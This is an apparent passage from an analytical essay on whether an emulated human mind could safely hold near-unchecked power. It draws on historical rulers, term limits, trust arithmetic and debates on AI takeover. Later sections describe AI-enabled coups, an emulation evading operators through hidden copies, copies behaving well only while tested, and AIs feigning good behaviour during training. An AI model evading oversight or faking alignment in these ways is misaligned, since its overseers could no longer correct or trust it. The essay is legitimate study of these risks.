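These numbers depend on one scholar's reading of many histories, and a ruler's errors are easy to spot once you know he fell. Treisman tried to allow for cases where no choice would have helped. *Democracy by Mistake*, his shorter account for general readers in Asterisk, gives the example of Juan de Dios Martínez Mera, a fraudulently elected president of Ecuador whom strikes and protests forced out during the Depression. But Treisman studied only episodes that ended in democratization. Rulers who kept power must have made mistakes too, so he makes no general claim that mistakes cause dictatorships to fall.

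Treisman's lower figure matters more for deciding whom to trust. Even where rulers chose to democratize, the theories that fit mostly describe people responding to a threat or a stalemate. Frederick VII of Denmark, one of his clearest examples of a deliberate choice, accepted a constitution in 1848, a year of revolutions across Europe.

### Staying past the limit

Constitutional term limits provide a simple test of whether rulers are willing to leave office. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) covers presidents who had reached the end of their permitted time in office since 2000. About a third tried to stay, none by openly ignoring the constitution. Most of them tried to amend it, and others asked friendly judges to reinterpret it or installed a stand-in.

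Vladimir Putin got around Russia's limit on consecutive terms by having Dmitry Medvedev serve as president from 2008 to 2012 while he was prime minister. Putin then returned to the presidency, and in 2020 he had the constitution changed so that he could stay until 2036. Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal argued in 2012 that his country's term limit didn't prevent him from running again because he had first taken office before it existed. The court agreed, but voters voted him out.

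About a third of the attempts to stay in office failed, usually because the public resisted, and rarely because judges intervened. In Burkina Faso, Blaise Compaoré tried to change the constitution in 2014 after 27 years in power. Crowds set fire to the parliament, and he fled the country. Two thirds of presidents left on time, which is encouraging, but many of them governed democracies where an attempt to stay would have been hopeless.

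### Four who gave up power

The usual examples of rulers who let go are few, and each of the four below faced some pressure to do so.

Diocletian became Roman emperor in 284, after fifty years in which soldiers had made and killed many emperors. He shared the work with three other rulers and abdicated in 305, the first emperor to do so voluntarily. He had been seriously ill the year before, and the Christian writer Lactantius claimed that his deputy Galerius bullied him into it. Lactantius hated both men for persecuting Christians, so his account is not very reliable. Diocletian retired to a palace on the Adriatic. His successors were soon fighting each other, and one of them later executed Diocletian's wife and daughter.

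George Washington gave up power twice. In 1783 he commanded an unpaid and angry army, and some of his officers were hinting that they might use force against Congress. He talked them out of it and resigned his command that December. In 1796, at 64, tired and sick of attacks in the newspapers, he declined to run for a third term as president. He would probably have won, but Congress, the courts and the next election would have limited his power.

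George Washington's power over the people he enslaved was much less limited than his power over the nation. His will ordered that 123 of them be freed, but only after he and his wife had both died. He gave up command of the nation but kept his slaves until he died, so a person who willingly gives up one kind of power won't necessarily give up another.

Chiang Ching-kuo inherited the leadership of Taiwan's ruling party from his father, for whom he had run the secret police. As president he let an illegal opposition party form in 1986 and ended 38 years of martial law in 1987. He was under a lot of pressure. The United States had stopped recognising his government in 1979, and American politicians were furious after agents of Taiwan's military intelligence arranged the murder of a critical writer in California in 1984. Chiang also had severe diabetes and knew he did not have long to live. He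 never gave up his own power and died in office in January 1988, but he had made it possible for his party to lose.

Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan comes closest to having given up power by free choice. He became king in 1972 at 16. In 1998 he asked the national assembly to pass a law letting two thirds of its members force a king to abdicate, which it reluctantly did. He also ordered a democratic constitution. In 2006, at 51, he gave the throne to his son, although many Bhutanese had asked him to stay. Voters elected the first parliament under the new constitution in 2008.

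King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan could, however, see what had happened to other Himalayan monarchies. India had absorbed Sikkim in 1975, and an uprising had stripped Nepal's king of his powers in the spring of 2006. Around 1990, after protests that included demands for democracy, Wangchuck's government forced out about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people, roughly a sixth of Bhutan's population. Most of them took no part in the elections he is famous for.

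These cases show that a ruler can give up power, but they are very weak evidence of how often that happens, because people remember them for being unusual. Of the four, only Diocletian and the king of Bhutan held near-unchecked power and gave it up while alive.

### When the ruler dies

Many rulers leave power only when they die, some of them by assassination. Once an attacker has fired the gun or the bomb has gone off, luck plays a large part in whether the leader dies, so leaders who were killed can be compared with leaders who survived. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded beside the place where he had been speaking. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) makes this comparison using only such attempts, 298 of them since 1875, of which 59 succeeded.

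Countries whose autocrat died in an assassination attempt were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than those whose autocrat survived one. Their later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow regular procedures. There was weaker evidence that assassinations made small conflicts worse.

The comparison assumes that successful attempts did not come at moments when the country was more likely to democratize anyway. *Leaders and Democratic Institutions*, Olken's lecture notes on the study, shows how this could fail with the example of the United States trying to kill Saddam Hussein on the eve of the 2003 invasion. If attackers always tried hardest when they were about to remove a regime by force, successful attempts would coincide with regime changes that the killing did not cause. Weapons could also bias the comparison, because attackers with guns succeed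 more often than attackers with bombs and may be more committed, since they are more likely to be caught. Jones and Olken therefore compared shootings with shootings and bombings with bombings. The comparison is also with autocrats who survived an attempt, so if survivors respond by cracking down, some of the gap comes from the crackdowns and not from the deaths of the other autocrats.

Natural deaths seem to change less than assassinations. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) found that regimes nearly always outlived dictators who died in office, at least at first. In North Korea, power has passed from father to son twice. An ailing ruler's circle has time to agree on an heir, which it lacks after an assassination. Over a longer period, departures of any kind may matter more. Treisman's article on leader turnover finds that rising income tends to bring democratic breakthroughs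 only after a dictator has left office, and that growth helps him stay in the short run.

When a ruler dies, his mistakes and hatreds lose their force even if the regime survives, as happened after the deaths of Stalin and Mao, whom nobody had been able to remove. Every other limit on power has failed against some ruler, but no ruler so far has escaped death. That limit would not apply to a ruler that could run indefinitely on a computer.

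Some rulers have tried to escape death. The first emperor of China, who unified the country in 221 BC, sent expeditions to look for a drug that would make him immortal. He died while travelling in 210 BC, at 49. According to the historian Sima Qian, his chief minister and a palace official hid the death for weeks, placing carts of fish near the imperial carriage to cover the smell. They forged an order telling his eldest son to kill himself and put a younger son on the throne. The dynasty collapsed within four years.

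## What carries over from rulers to an emulated person

For weeks after China's first emperor died, the officials who controlled access to his carriage gave orders in his name. An emulated person would similarly depend on whoever controlled its computers. A committee that controlled them could switch the emulation off or replace it, but perhaps nobody could if the emulation controlled them itself.

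The record of rulers applies differently to trusting one person than to trusting one emulated mind. A ruler's conduct came partly from his mind and partly from his situation, meaning the rivals, advisers, illnesses and limits he faced. A faithful scan would copy the mind, but much of the situation would be new.

### Would a scan copy the taste for power?

If power corrupts because of something in the human brain, a good copy would include it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed an evolutionary reason in a 2008 essay, which the forum post *[SEQ RERUN] Why Does Power Corrupt?* summarises. In small ancestral groups, a man who won power and used it to take several wives and feed his own children better would leave more descendants. He would win few followers by announcing that plan, and he might fail to hide it because people are not perfect liars. Evolution would therefore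 favour young men who honestly believed that the old leaders were corrupt and had to go. They would discover only later that they enjoyed power and thought they deserved its rewards.

On this account, a candidate's sincere good intentions are little evidence of how he would behave in power, because he has never felt its effect on him. Yudkowsky still thought people could resist. After a reporter treated him unfairly, he began writing his own version of events and realised that nobody would stop him from telling only his side. He felt a rush of pleasure, recognised it as the temptation of power and waited for it to fade. In his view, even someone who overcomes the temptation should still look for ways to avoid taking power, and anyone who claims to have no other ethical choice has a great deal to prove.

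This story is plausible but has very little evidence behind it. Yudkowsky mentioned that hunter-gatherer bands tend to stop any one man from rising far above the others, which would have left fewer chances to benefit from power. One commenter objected that people may differ a lot in how they respond to power. Another suggested that Stalin may never have changed, and that he may always have thought communism was worth sending his opponents to camps but lacked the means to do it. If so, a committee could learn something useful by asking candidates what they would sacrifice for their ideals.

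Experiments have not settled how strong the effect is. Some small studies found that people of higher social class behaved more selfishly, but Korndörfer, Schmukle and Egloff (2015), using large surveys from several countries, mostly found that higher-class people gave and volunteered more. Social class is also a poor proxy for the power to command an army.

### Six causes, with and without a switch

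The entries in this table are inferences, since nobody has observed an emulated person. "Operators" are the people who control the computers.

| Cause of rulers' conduct | If operators control the computers | If the emulation controls them |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by ambition | Weak if a committee chooses well, stronger if people compete or pay to be scanned | Returns if several emulations compete for computers |
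| Dependence on supporters | Becomes dependence on the operators | Fades as AI systems replace soldiers and officials |
| Fear and flattery | Both continue, with the operators as the main thing to fear | Less fear, about as much flattery |
| Ageing and illness | Gone, but copying errors could have similar effects | The same |
| Death and succession | Operators can end its rule and choose a successor | Gone, unless someone destroys every copy |
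| Scale and speed of power | Limited by the machines that operators provide | Grows with every machine it acquires |

Selection by ambition is the easiest of these to reduce. A committee can look for someone with no wish to rule, which no party struggle or civil war has ever done. The process could still select ambitious people. Scanning destroys the brain, so volunteers would have to accept death in the hope that the copy would really be them, and people eager to do that for a chance to govern may not be modest. Money would matter too, because *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the cost of the microscopes for scanning one human brain at $1–2 billion.

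Selection could also start again after the scan. If emulations can copy themselves, those best at getting and keeping computers will become the most common, whatever qualities the committee was looking for. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman expected competition to favour groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought such groups could solve cooperation problems that ordinary governments cannot, but might also override human values.

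Dependence on supporters made some rulers crueller and restrained others. Stalin killed party colleagues who might have removed him, while Hitler halted the gassing of disabled patients after a bishop's protest. Even with copies of itself, an emulation would still need other people, at least at first. According to the emulation memo, running one copy at human speed would take about 20,000 high-end AI chips and cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. A thousand copies could staff only a small civil service and no army, yet they would need half of the AI chips forecast in the memo for the end of 2026.

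The chips needed to run one emulation could instead run more than a thousand instances of a leading AI model, so ordinary AI is more likely than emulations to replace soldiers, police and clerks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* that living politicians and company heads could also use AI this way. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse, but AI systems loyal to one person could do those people's work.

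A ruler who needed nobody would have less reason to jail rivals or pay off generals. He would also lose the settled bandit's reason, in Olson's account, for looking after his subjects, because his income would come from machines, not taxpayers. How people fared would then depend almost entirely on what he wanted. They might do better under a kind ruler than under any king who had to buy his nobles' loyalty, but under an indifferent one they would have lost much of what kept earlier subjects fed.

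The problem of flattery would carry over almost entirely. A commenter under the summary of Yudkowsky's essay argued that rulers who follow their appetites tend to want a few familiar things, such as many sexual partners, while rulers misled by yes-men can end up doing almost anything. Mao's backyard furnaces are a good example of what yes-men can encourage. The commenter recommended an official opposition, which gives critics a recognised job. An emulation could ask its own copies for criticism, and they might be less afraid to give it. But they would share its blind spots, so an idea that seemed sensible to the emulation would probably seem sensible to them too.

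How much an emulated person feared losing power would depend on the operators. An emulation that expected them to delete it would have the same reason to cling to power as a ruler who expected prison or exile. The operators could reduce that fear by promising it a comfortable retirement on a smaller computer, but only if it believed them.

An emulation would not age, so an emulated Qianlong might have gone on governing as he did at 45. But it would not fall ill either, and illness has sometimes led rulers to relax their control, as it may have done with Diocletian and Chiang Ching-kuo. The scanned brain might already be old, since the people with the longest records of good conduct are seldom young.

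Errors in copying could resemble an undiagnosed illness. The emulation memo draws on the effects of drugs. Sedatives impair memory, and some antidepressants change how people process emotions. Yet people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. A flawed copy might therefore talk just like the original while its moods and judgement drifted from the original's, and even old friends could fail to notice.

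Death has ended bad reigns, but it has also replaced good rulers with worse ones. Marcus Aurelius died and left the empire to Commodus, but an emulated Marcus could have kept ruling. In the discussion of Tom Davidson's essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a commenter lists advantages that even Stalin would have over a runaway AI. He has to sleep, he has one body that other people can harm, and he will die, perhaps leaving kinder heirs. Another commenter replies that a human with powerful AI might do without sleep, survive any assassin and stop ageing. An emulated brain might still need something like sleep, but it would have no single body for anyone to attack.

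An emulation's power would also be limited in scale and speed. The memo estimates that an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. Ten times looks out of reach, because the chips must exchange results after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. Even at five times, the emulation could have most of a working week to plan between one day's parliamentary sitting and the next. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concluded that the technology would be safer if it arrived early, while slow processors would make its effects more gradual. But if human-level AI comes first, as the memo expects, chips will already be plentiful.

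A greater danger of scale is that copies of one person in every ministry would tend to make the same mistakes. During the Great Leap Forward, fewer people starved in provinces whose leaders followed Mao's policies less enthusiastically, but a government of copies would have no such variation among its leaders.

### Copying, pausing, inspecting and restoring

Operators could do several things to an emulation that nobody could do to a king. For example, before giving the emulation any power, they could put a copy of it in a simulated world, let the copy believe it ruled a country, and watch what it did.

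Such tests would be expensive and incomplete. A short trial might miss a decline like Qianlong's, which took decades to appear. On the memo's figures, a thirty-year test run at five times human speed would take six years and cost about $2 billion. If the person would turn cruel in one in a hundred situations, a single test would almost certainly miss it. A series of 300 varied tests would have a 95% chance of including at least one such situation, but would cost more than $600 billion. An intelligent copy might also suspect a test, especially if it knew it was an emulation, and behave well until the test was over.

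Being able to pause an emulated ruler would help most in a fast-moving disaster. After the Lushan meeting, the Chinese party took sixteen months to retreat from the Great Leap Forward. A committee able to pause an emulated Mao could have done so immediately and then debated what to do.

Operators could record the state of every simulated neuron, but they would still have to work out what the emulation believed or intended, which limits how useful inspection is at present. According to the memo, researchers have much better insight into the internal states of language models, and will have put far more effort into designing and testing them. The memo also questions whether even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in such unusual circumstances.

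Restoring an earlier state is the most direct answer to the corruption effect. If an emulated ruler changed for the worse in office, operators could bring back the person they had chosen. The memo estimates that the saved state would take up 3–5 petabytes. At the memo's cloud prices, storing it for a month would cost $60,000–100,000, about the same as running the emulation for two hours.

But the restored person would have forgotten everything since the save, including any lessons from mistakes. It would have the same brain that had already gone wrong once, and in similar circumstances it might well go wrong in a similar way. It would also have to learn about the intervening years from its operators' notes, so the operators could decide what it believed about its own reign.

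One commenter on Davidson's essay suggests a mind that never changes, because power could not corrupt it. The suggestion was about AI models, which can work without learning anything permanent. It fits a brain badly because, according to the memo, an emulation with fixed connections would probably behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. To be useful, an emulated ruler would have to learn, and it would probably change as it learned.

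### Whoever holds the switch is a check

A committee that can pause or restore an emulation has more control over it than most parliaments have over a prime minister. The emulation would score 7 on Polity's scale of executive constraints, because it would face a body at least equal to it in power. The history of near-unchecked rulers would then be the wrong comparison. Proposals that rely on such a committee get much of their safety from it, so they do not show that one good person is safe with unlimited power.

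The committee would hold enormous power, and someone would need the power to remove its members. Rome's Praetorian Guard could check an emperor by killing him. In AD 193 the guards murdered Pertinax, who had tried to discipline them, and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

Even a well-behaved committee might lose control gradually, as dictators' allies do in Svolik's account. An emulation could ask for a backup data centre, then for a say in who maintains it, and each request might seem reasonable. Eckersley and Sandberg think much depends on computer security. In their view, emulation is comparatively safe if owners can reliably control who uses their processors, but more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. Being able to switch an emulation off is of little use once it has a copy running on a machine the committee doesn't know about.

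There may also be moral reasons not to use the switch. A faithful emulation might be conscious, and deleting its last year of memories could be a serious wrong. Saad (2025) discusses this tension between controlling digital minds and treating them ethically. A committee that had picked someone for their goodness and worked with them for years might find it very hard to erase them on suspicion. If it gave the emulation the legal rights of a person, the law might no longer allow the committee to erase them.

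According to *Superintelligence 22*, a reading group's notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson favours designing good institutions instead of worrying about the values of future machines. Besley and Kudamatsu's model of insiders who can remove a ruler partly supports this view, but even there the ruler's values still matter whenever the insiders have too much to lose by acting.

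### A human starting point

*Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, sets out Bostrom's doubts about several reasons for thinking that emulations would be safer than other kinds of AI. People understand how humans behave, but they have less idea how a modified emulation would behave. An emulation would inherit human values, but copying those accurately may require a better scan than copying someone's ability to do useful work. And humans are often not very nice, so human nature may not be a good template.

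A company could tell within days whether an emulated engineer was good at engineering, but it might take years to find out that the copy was slightly less patient or less honest than the original. By then the copy could be running something important.

Bostrom's remaining reason was that emulations might slow the rise of machine intelligence and so make it easier to control. He was unsure about this too, and a slower rise would leave more groups competing for power. On balance he thought emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition to machine intelligence. But a second transition, to AI that doesn't copy a brain, might follow, and it was unclear whether the two together would be safer. He also expected emulation to extend the lead of whichever group got it first, which might let that group develop further AI with little disturbance but would also concentrate power.

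Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, similarly held that emulation is not a stable end state, though it may help people build safe AI. On this view, an emulated person would be a temporary authority, rather like the emergency dictators Mill was prepared to accept. Historically, temporary authority has been hard to take back, and many presidents have tried to stay in office past even a written term limit.

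*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes the hope that a true human emulation could improve itself and prevent an AI catastrophe. It also describes an argument that the research leading there could give dangerous knowledge to people building AI. The more an emulation improves itself, the less the original person's character is a reason to trust it. The emulation memo points out that small chemical changes already alter personality, and making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger change. After enough of these changes, neither the person's own record nor the record of human rulers would be a good guide to what the emulation would do.

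### Rule that never ends

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values almost perfectly, and to build institutions that would pursue them for millions of years, plausibly trillions. Computers can keep digital information exact by comparing copies and correcting errors. Every dynasty and party has had to rely on each generation to share the aims of the one before, but institutions staffed by AI would not. An external rival or rebellion could end such an institution's rule only by defeating it, which may be impossible if the institution is already dominant.

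Their claim is about what is feasible, and a ruler who can live forever may still change his mind, retire or share power. But any chance of going wrong adds up over a long reign. If a ruler had a 2% chance (an invented number) of turning permanently bad in each decade, the risk would be about 6% over thirty years and 64% over five hundred. Operators could lower an emulated ruler's risk by regularly restoring an earlier state, if they were still in control.

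Repeatedly restoring a ruler to the same state would also preserve the errors of his period, some of which even the best people share. Nicholas I of Russia thought serfdom was an evil but that abolishing it immediately would be worse. If he had been an emulation that his officials restored every decade, the serfs, whom his son freed, might have waited much longer for their freedom.

Taken to its limit, Olson's argument is a case for a ruler with a very long horizon. A ruler who expects to be around in three hundred years has more reason than any elected government to protect forests, rivers and the climate, and he has no heirs to fight over the throne. The growth record of long reigns is not encouraging. Some of the likely reasons, such as old age and the search for an heir, would not apply to an emulation, but flatterers could keep replacing independent colleagues indefinitely.

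### Has anyone ever held this kind of power?

A commenter on Davidson's essay objected that history can't show what a person would do with complete power over the world, because nobody has ever had it. If so, much of this comparison is pointless. Past conquerors had practical reasons to get along with at least some people. Hitler protected his inner circle while he carried out a genocide, which the commenter put down to his need for their cooperation. The commenter thought it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could easily have replaced anyone, including with AI.

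Another commenter replied that we do know a lot about what people want. Once they have enough food and shelter, they mostly want something from other people, such as love, respect or fear. A dictator who enjoys making everyone cower needs people who cower, and the commenter doubted that AI imitations would satisfy him. The commenter concluded that almost no human ruler would want everyone else dead.

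This is a reasonable argument against extinction, but a much weaker one for good treatment. Nero wanted applause and, according to Suetonius, let nobody leave the theatre while he sang. The first commenter likewise noted that dictators have often used fear to get what they want from people. The same commenter predicted that AI companions could be funnier, more attractive and friendlier than human ones, so an uncaring ruler might not need people even for company. The second guessed that the need for human company is too deep for AI companions to satisfy. Neither had much evidence, though an emulation might be more open to artificial company than a living dictator, because it would be software itself and would know living people mainly through cameras and screens.

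The objection about precedent is right that every ruler needed some human help, but some rulers could do without a particular group of people, and those cases are some evidence. Qianlong didn't need the Dzungars, and after his armies destroyed them, his government settled other peoples on their land. Leopold needed Congolese labour but not Congolese consent, and had no parliament to answer to there. Both rulers treated the people they could disregard far worse than those whose support they needed.

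A more optimistic commenter in the same discussion argued that people seldom have strong preferences about faraway places, so regions far enough away might be left in peace even under a terrible dictator. Someone replied that a ruler who wanted resources would have every reason to reach them. Leopold seems to have had little interest in how people in the Congo lived, but his desire for money from its rubber was enough to keep him from leaving them in peace.

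The lack of precedent is also no reason for optimism. There are no historical examples of the greatest power a person could hold, and Acton, in his letter to Creighton, wanted the presumption against holders of power to grow with their power. Someone who wants to hand over that much power has to find other evidence that it would be safe.

The two commenters also disagreed about what would count as a catastrophe. One thought that keeping some people alive but powerless was ethically not very different from extinction. The other thought it was extremely different, because survivors might one day live under something better. That hope depends partly on the ruler eventually losing power. Chinese villagers got household farming back only after Mao died. An emulated Mao who controlled his own computers would not have died of old age, so the villagers would have had to persuade him to allow it.

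## Turning the record into odds, and comparing the alternative

A committee thinking of giving an emulated person great power would need to estimate how likely that is to go well. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when a new trial has few patients and an older one had many. Ignoring the older patients wastes information, but they may have been sicker or had different care, so treating them exactly like the new patients can bias the result.

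One solution is the power prior, which counts each past case as a fraction of a new one. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, review this method and several newer ones. For an outcome that is simply good or bad, the estimate is

p = (a + wk) ÷ (a + b + wn)

where n is the number of past rulers, k is the number who did well, and w is how relevant each one is, from 0 to 1. The starting view is a and b, as if someone had already watched a imaginary rulers do well and b do badly. *Hi3+3* (2020), a method for finding safe doses of a drug, applies the same idea to the share of patients whom each dose harms.

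As an invented example, suppose 4 of 40 rulers did well and a and b are both 1, which represents a weakly held belief that the chances are even.

| Relevance of each ruler (w) | Number of full cases the 40 rulers are worth | Calculation | Estimated chance of doing well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 ÷ 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.4 ÷ 6 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 3 ÷ 22 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 40 | 5 ÷ 42 | 0.12 |

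Even if the record is given only a tenth of full relevance, it more than halves the estimate. Someone who rejects the record, perhaps because nobody has ever held this kind of power, is left with the initial 50% and still has to defend it.

The starting view matters a lot when w is small. Someone who thinks a carefully chosen person has a 90% chance of behaving well might set a at 9 and b at 1. The estimate is then 9.4 ÷ 14, or 0.67, when w is 0.1, and 0.26 when w is 1. Two people could therefore agree about every ruler and still put the emulation's chance of behaving well at 23% and 67%.

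### Choosing the weight

According to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), the method's inventors meant the weight to express how much the old data differ from the new. Newer versions estimate it by checking whether the two sets of results agree, and reduce it if they conflict. There are no results from emulated people to compare with the rulers', so the weight has to come from a judgement about causes. It should be higher for an emulation that controls its own computers than for one that a committee can switch off.

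Lowering w only moves the estimate towards the starting view, so it doesn't correct for a known difference between rulers and the new person. If a committee can screen out cruel candidates, its choice has a better chance than the average ruler. That advantage has to be included in a and b, and the committee should be able to justify its size.

If each ruler gets a separate weight, it would be safer to base it on how he came to power and what limits he faced, and to set it before looking at how he behaved. Marcus Aurelius may seem a better model for a kind volunteer than Stalin, but if the four good rulers in the example get a weight of 0.5 and the other 36 keep 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.23 to 0.39 without any new evidence.

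### Which rulers, and what counts as doing well

The table below uses invented figures for three reference classes and two definitions of doing well. The starting view is still a = b = 1.

| Reference class | Rulers | w | Clearly improved the country | Estimate | Avoided disaster | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All autocrats | 200 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.17 | 180 | 0.83 |
| Hereditary rulers | 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.25 | 48 | 0.88 |
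| Reformers | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.79 |

Reformers look like the closest match to a well-meaning person, but the group is biased toward success unless it includes only rulers whom observers called reformers before the results were known.

Each group of rulers can have its own weight, as long as no ruler is counted twice. If the 50 hereditary rulers are among the 200 autocrats, the other 150 include 10 who clearly improved their countries. A weight of 0.2 for the hereditary rulers and 0.05 for the others gives (1 + 2 + 0.5) ÷ (2 + 10 + 7.5), or about 0.18.

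The definition of doing well changes the answer far more than the choice of class does, and this is also true with real data. With w at 0.1, Rizio and Skali's counts of growth-positive and growth-negative autocrats give a new ruler a 5% chance of clearly raising growth and a 92% chance of not clearly damaging it.

### When trusting someone pays

A probability doesn't settle whether to trust someone, because that also depends on the stakes. The sociologist James Coleman treated trust as a bet. Coleman (1982), in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, argued that it is worth placing if

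p ÷ (1 − p) > L ÷ G

where p is the chance that the other person proves trustworthy, G is the gain if they do and L is the loss if they don't. One of his examples is a London merchant bank, Hambros, which took a phone call one Friday from a Norwegian shipowner. An Amsterdam shipyard was refusing to release his ship without £200,000 in cash. Hambros arranged the payment within minutes, with no contract, in the hope of future business. If that business was worth £10,000 (an invented figure), the bank needed to be more than 95% sure of him.

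Coleman's rule compares trusting with getting nothing. A committee choosing a ruler has other options, and the best of them has some value A. Trusting is then better only if pG − (1 − p)L is greater than A, which rearranges to

p > (A + L) ÷ (G + L)

Suppose that A is zero. If the gain and loss are equal, trust pays when p is above 0.5. If the loss is ten times the gain, p has to be above 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91. Neither 0.23 nor 0.12 reaches the lower of these thresholds. The value of the alternative can change this a great deal:

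| Value of the alternative (A) | Probability needed if G = 1 and L = 1 | Probability needed if G = 1 and L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| −5 | Any | 0.45 |

The stakes have to match the definition of doing well. Suppose that of the 200 invented autocrats, 20 did a lot of good (worth 1 each), 160 made no difference and 20 caused a disaster (worth −10 each). The average is a loss of 0.9 per autocrat. For simplicity, the table uses raw shares, without weights or a starting view, and treats the alternative as worth zero.

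| | "Well" means clearly improving the country | "Well" means avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Share who did well (p) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average gain from those who did well (G) | 1 | 0.11 |
| Average loss from the others (L) | 1.11 | 10 |
| Probability needed | 0.53 | 0.99 |

Trusting such a ruler is a bad bet by either definition. It is easy to mistakenly compare the 90% from the second column with the 53% from the first, for example by calling nine rulers in ten tolerable and then treating the tenth as merely disappointing.

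Coleman also distinguished advisers, who lose credibility if they recommend the wrong person, from guarantors, who have to cover the loss. Hambros was a guarantor, because it owed the Amsterdam bank that paid the yard whether or not the shipowner repaid Hambros. A committee recommending someone for emulation could only be an adviser, because it couldn't compensate a population for the harm a tyrant did. Its confidence should therefore count for less than a bank's.

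### How bad would the alternative have to be?

People who propose an emulated guardian usually see a runaway AI as the alternative. The threshold shows how likely an AI takeover would have to be to justify the guardian. Suppose that a takeover would be as bad as the worst human ruler, at −10, that the future is otherwise worth zero, and that q is the chance of a takeover if nobody empowers an emulation. Then A is −10q and, with G at 1 and L at 10, the probability needed is (10 − 10q) ÷ 11.

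At the estimate of p = 0.23, trusting the emulation is the better choice only if the chance of an AI takeover is above about 74%. At 0.12, the threshold is 87%. Both figures assume that an emulated ruler would completely remove the danger from AI, which is generous. If an AI takeover would be only half as bad as a terrible human ruler, trusting the emulation at p = 0.23 is never justified, because its expected value is −7.4 and even a certain takeover has a value of −5. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether a runaway AI would be worse than a bad human ruler.

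### Davidson's argument that the human could be worse

*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over for itself. Tom Davidson published it through the research organisation Forethought in January 2025 and updated it that May. He calls it a rough research note and is not very confident in its conclusions.

He argues that humans fall far short of their own moral standards because evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it. Ordinary life does the same, since nobody can watch a person all the time or read their thoughts. AI developers can choose to reward only good behaviour in a model, and can monitor it much more closely than any parent or employer can monitor a person. He thought the models of the time were already more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He therefore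 expects a future AI to meet human standards better than a person picked at random.

But a random AI or a random person might not seize power. Learning that one did should lower our opinion of it, and by more if we were uncertain of its character to begin with. To illustrate how much this can matter, suppose each person and each AI has a score for how good its values are, the scores are spread in a bell curve, and only those scoring below −1 would take over.

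| | Average score | Standard deviation | Average score of those who would take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| AIs | 1 | 3 | −2.8 |

The AIs are better on average, but those that take over are worse. Davidson accepts this reasoning but thinks it overstates the case against AI. He thinks taking over depends more on whether someone respects the law and accepts correction than on what they ultimately want. An AI could care about human welfare and still seize power to promote it. A takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but only moderate evidence that its other values were bad.

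Davidson thinks that taking over the world would also be strong evidence of a person's bad character. People's morals vary enormously, and those willing to seize the world are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. They may also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which he considers less likely in an AI. But he notes that many cruel people are cruel for personal gain, so a ruler who already had everything might behave better. Overall, he leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad. A commenter on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* read the same arguments and thought a human takeover would probably be better.

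### Alien goals and extinction

The main reply is that an AI capable of taking over might want something no human wants. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the pessimistic argument that most goals an AI might have would lead to a future about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Some of these goals would be useful for a while. For example, an AI that wanted only to maximise a company's revenue could make the company rich before it gained enough influence to pursue revenue in disastrous ways.

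Davidson doubts that an AI would care about anything so alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that humans and AIs both learn, and that machine-learning research supports this. A commenter objected that networks trained by reward often learn a goal their trainers didn't intend. In a well-known example, a system meant to recognise tumours in photographs learned to recognise the measuring rulers beside them. Another commenter replied that this is evidence that AIs can learn the wrong goal, but not that they learn incomprehensible ones, since anyone can understand looking for a ruler. The first commenter agreed, but still expected the mistaken goals of more complex systems to be harder to put into human terms, though only as an intuition.

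Others who replied doubt that good behaviour during training is much evidence of good motives. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well while its developers could still change it, whatever it wanted, because that would get it the best reward. If so, Davidson's comparison between evolution and AI training is much weaker, because developers would be rewarding good conduct without selecting for good motives. Candidates for emulation could pretend too, but a person has usually lived for decades before anyone considers giving them near-unchecked power, and few people pretend for that long with nothing yet to gain.

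The two kinds of takeover differ most in their risk of extinction. Almost no human wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI might cause it as a side effect of pursuing something else. A contributor to the forum discussion of *A question I was thinking about the other evening* thought that an AI would probably kill everyone, but that if it didn't, the future would probably be nice, though rather stuck in 21st-century morality. The contributor thought powerful humans were much less likely to kill everyone, but worried that they are too often comfortable with a king living in paradise while others do not. For a reader who thinks extinction is far worse than any tyranny, this favours the human, and an AI takeover would need a much lower score than the −10 in the earlier calculation.

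### How the models of 2025 bear on later ones

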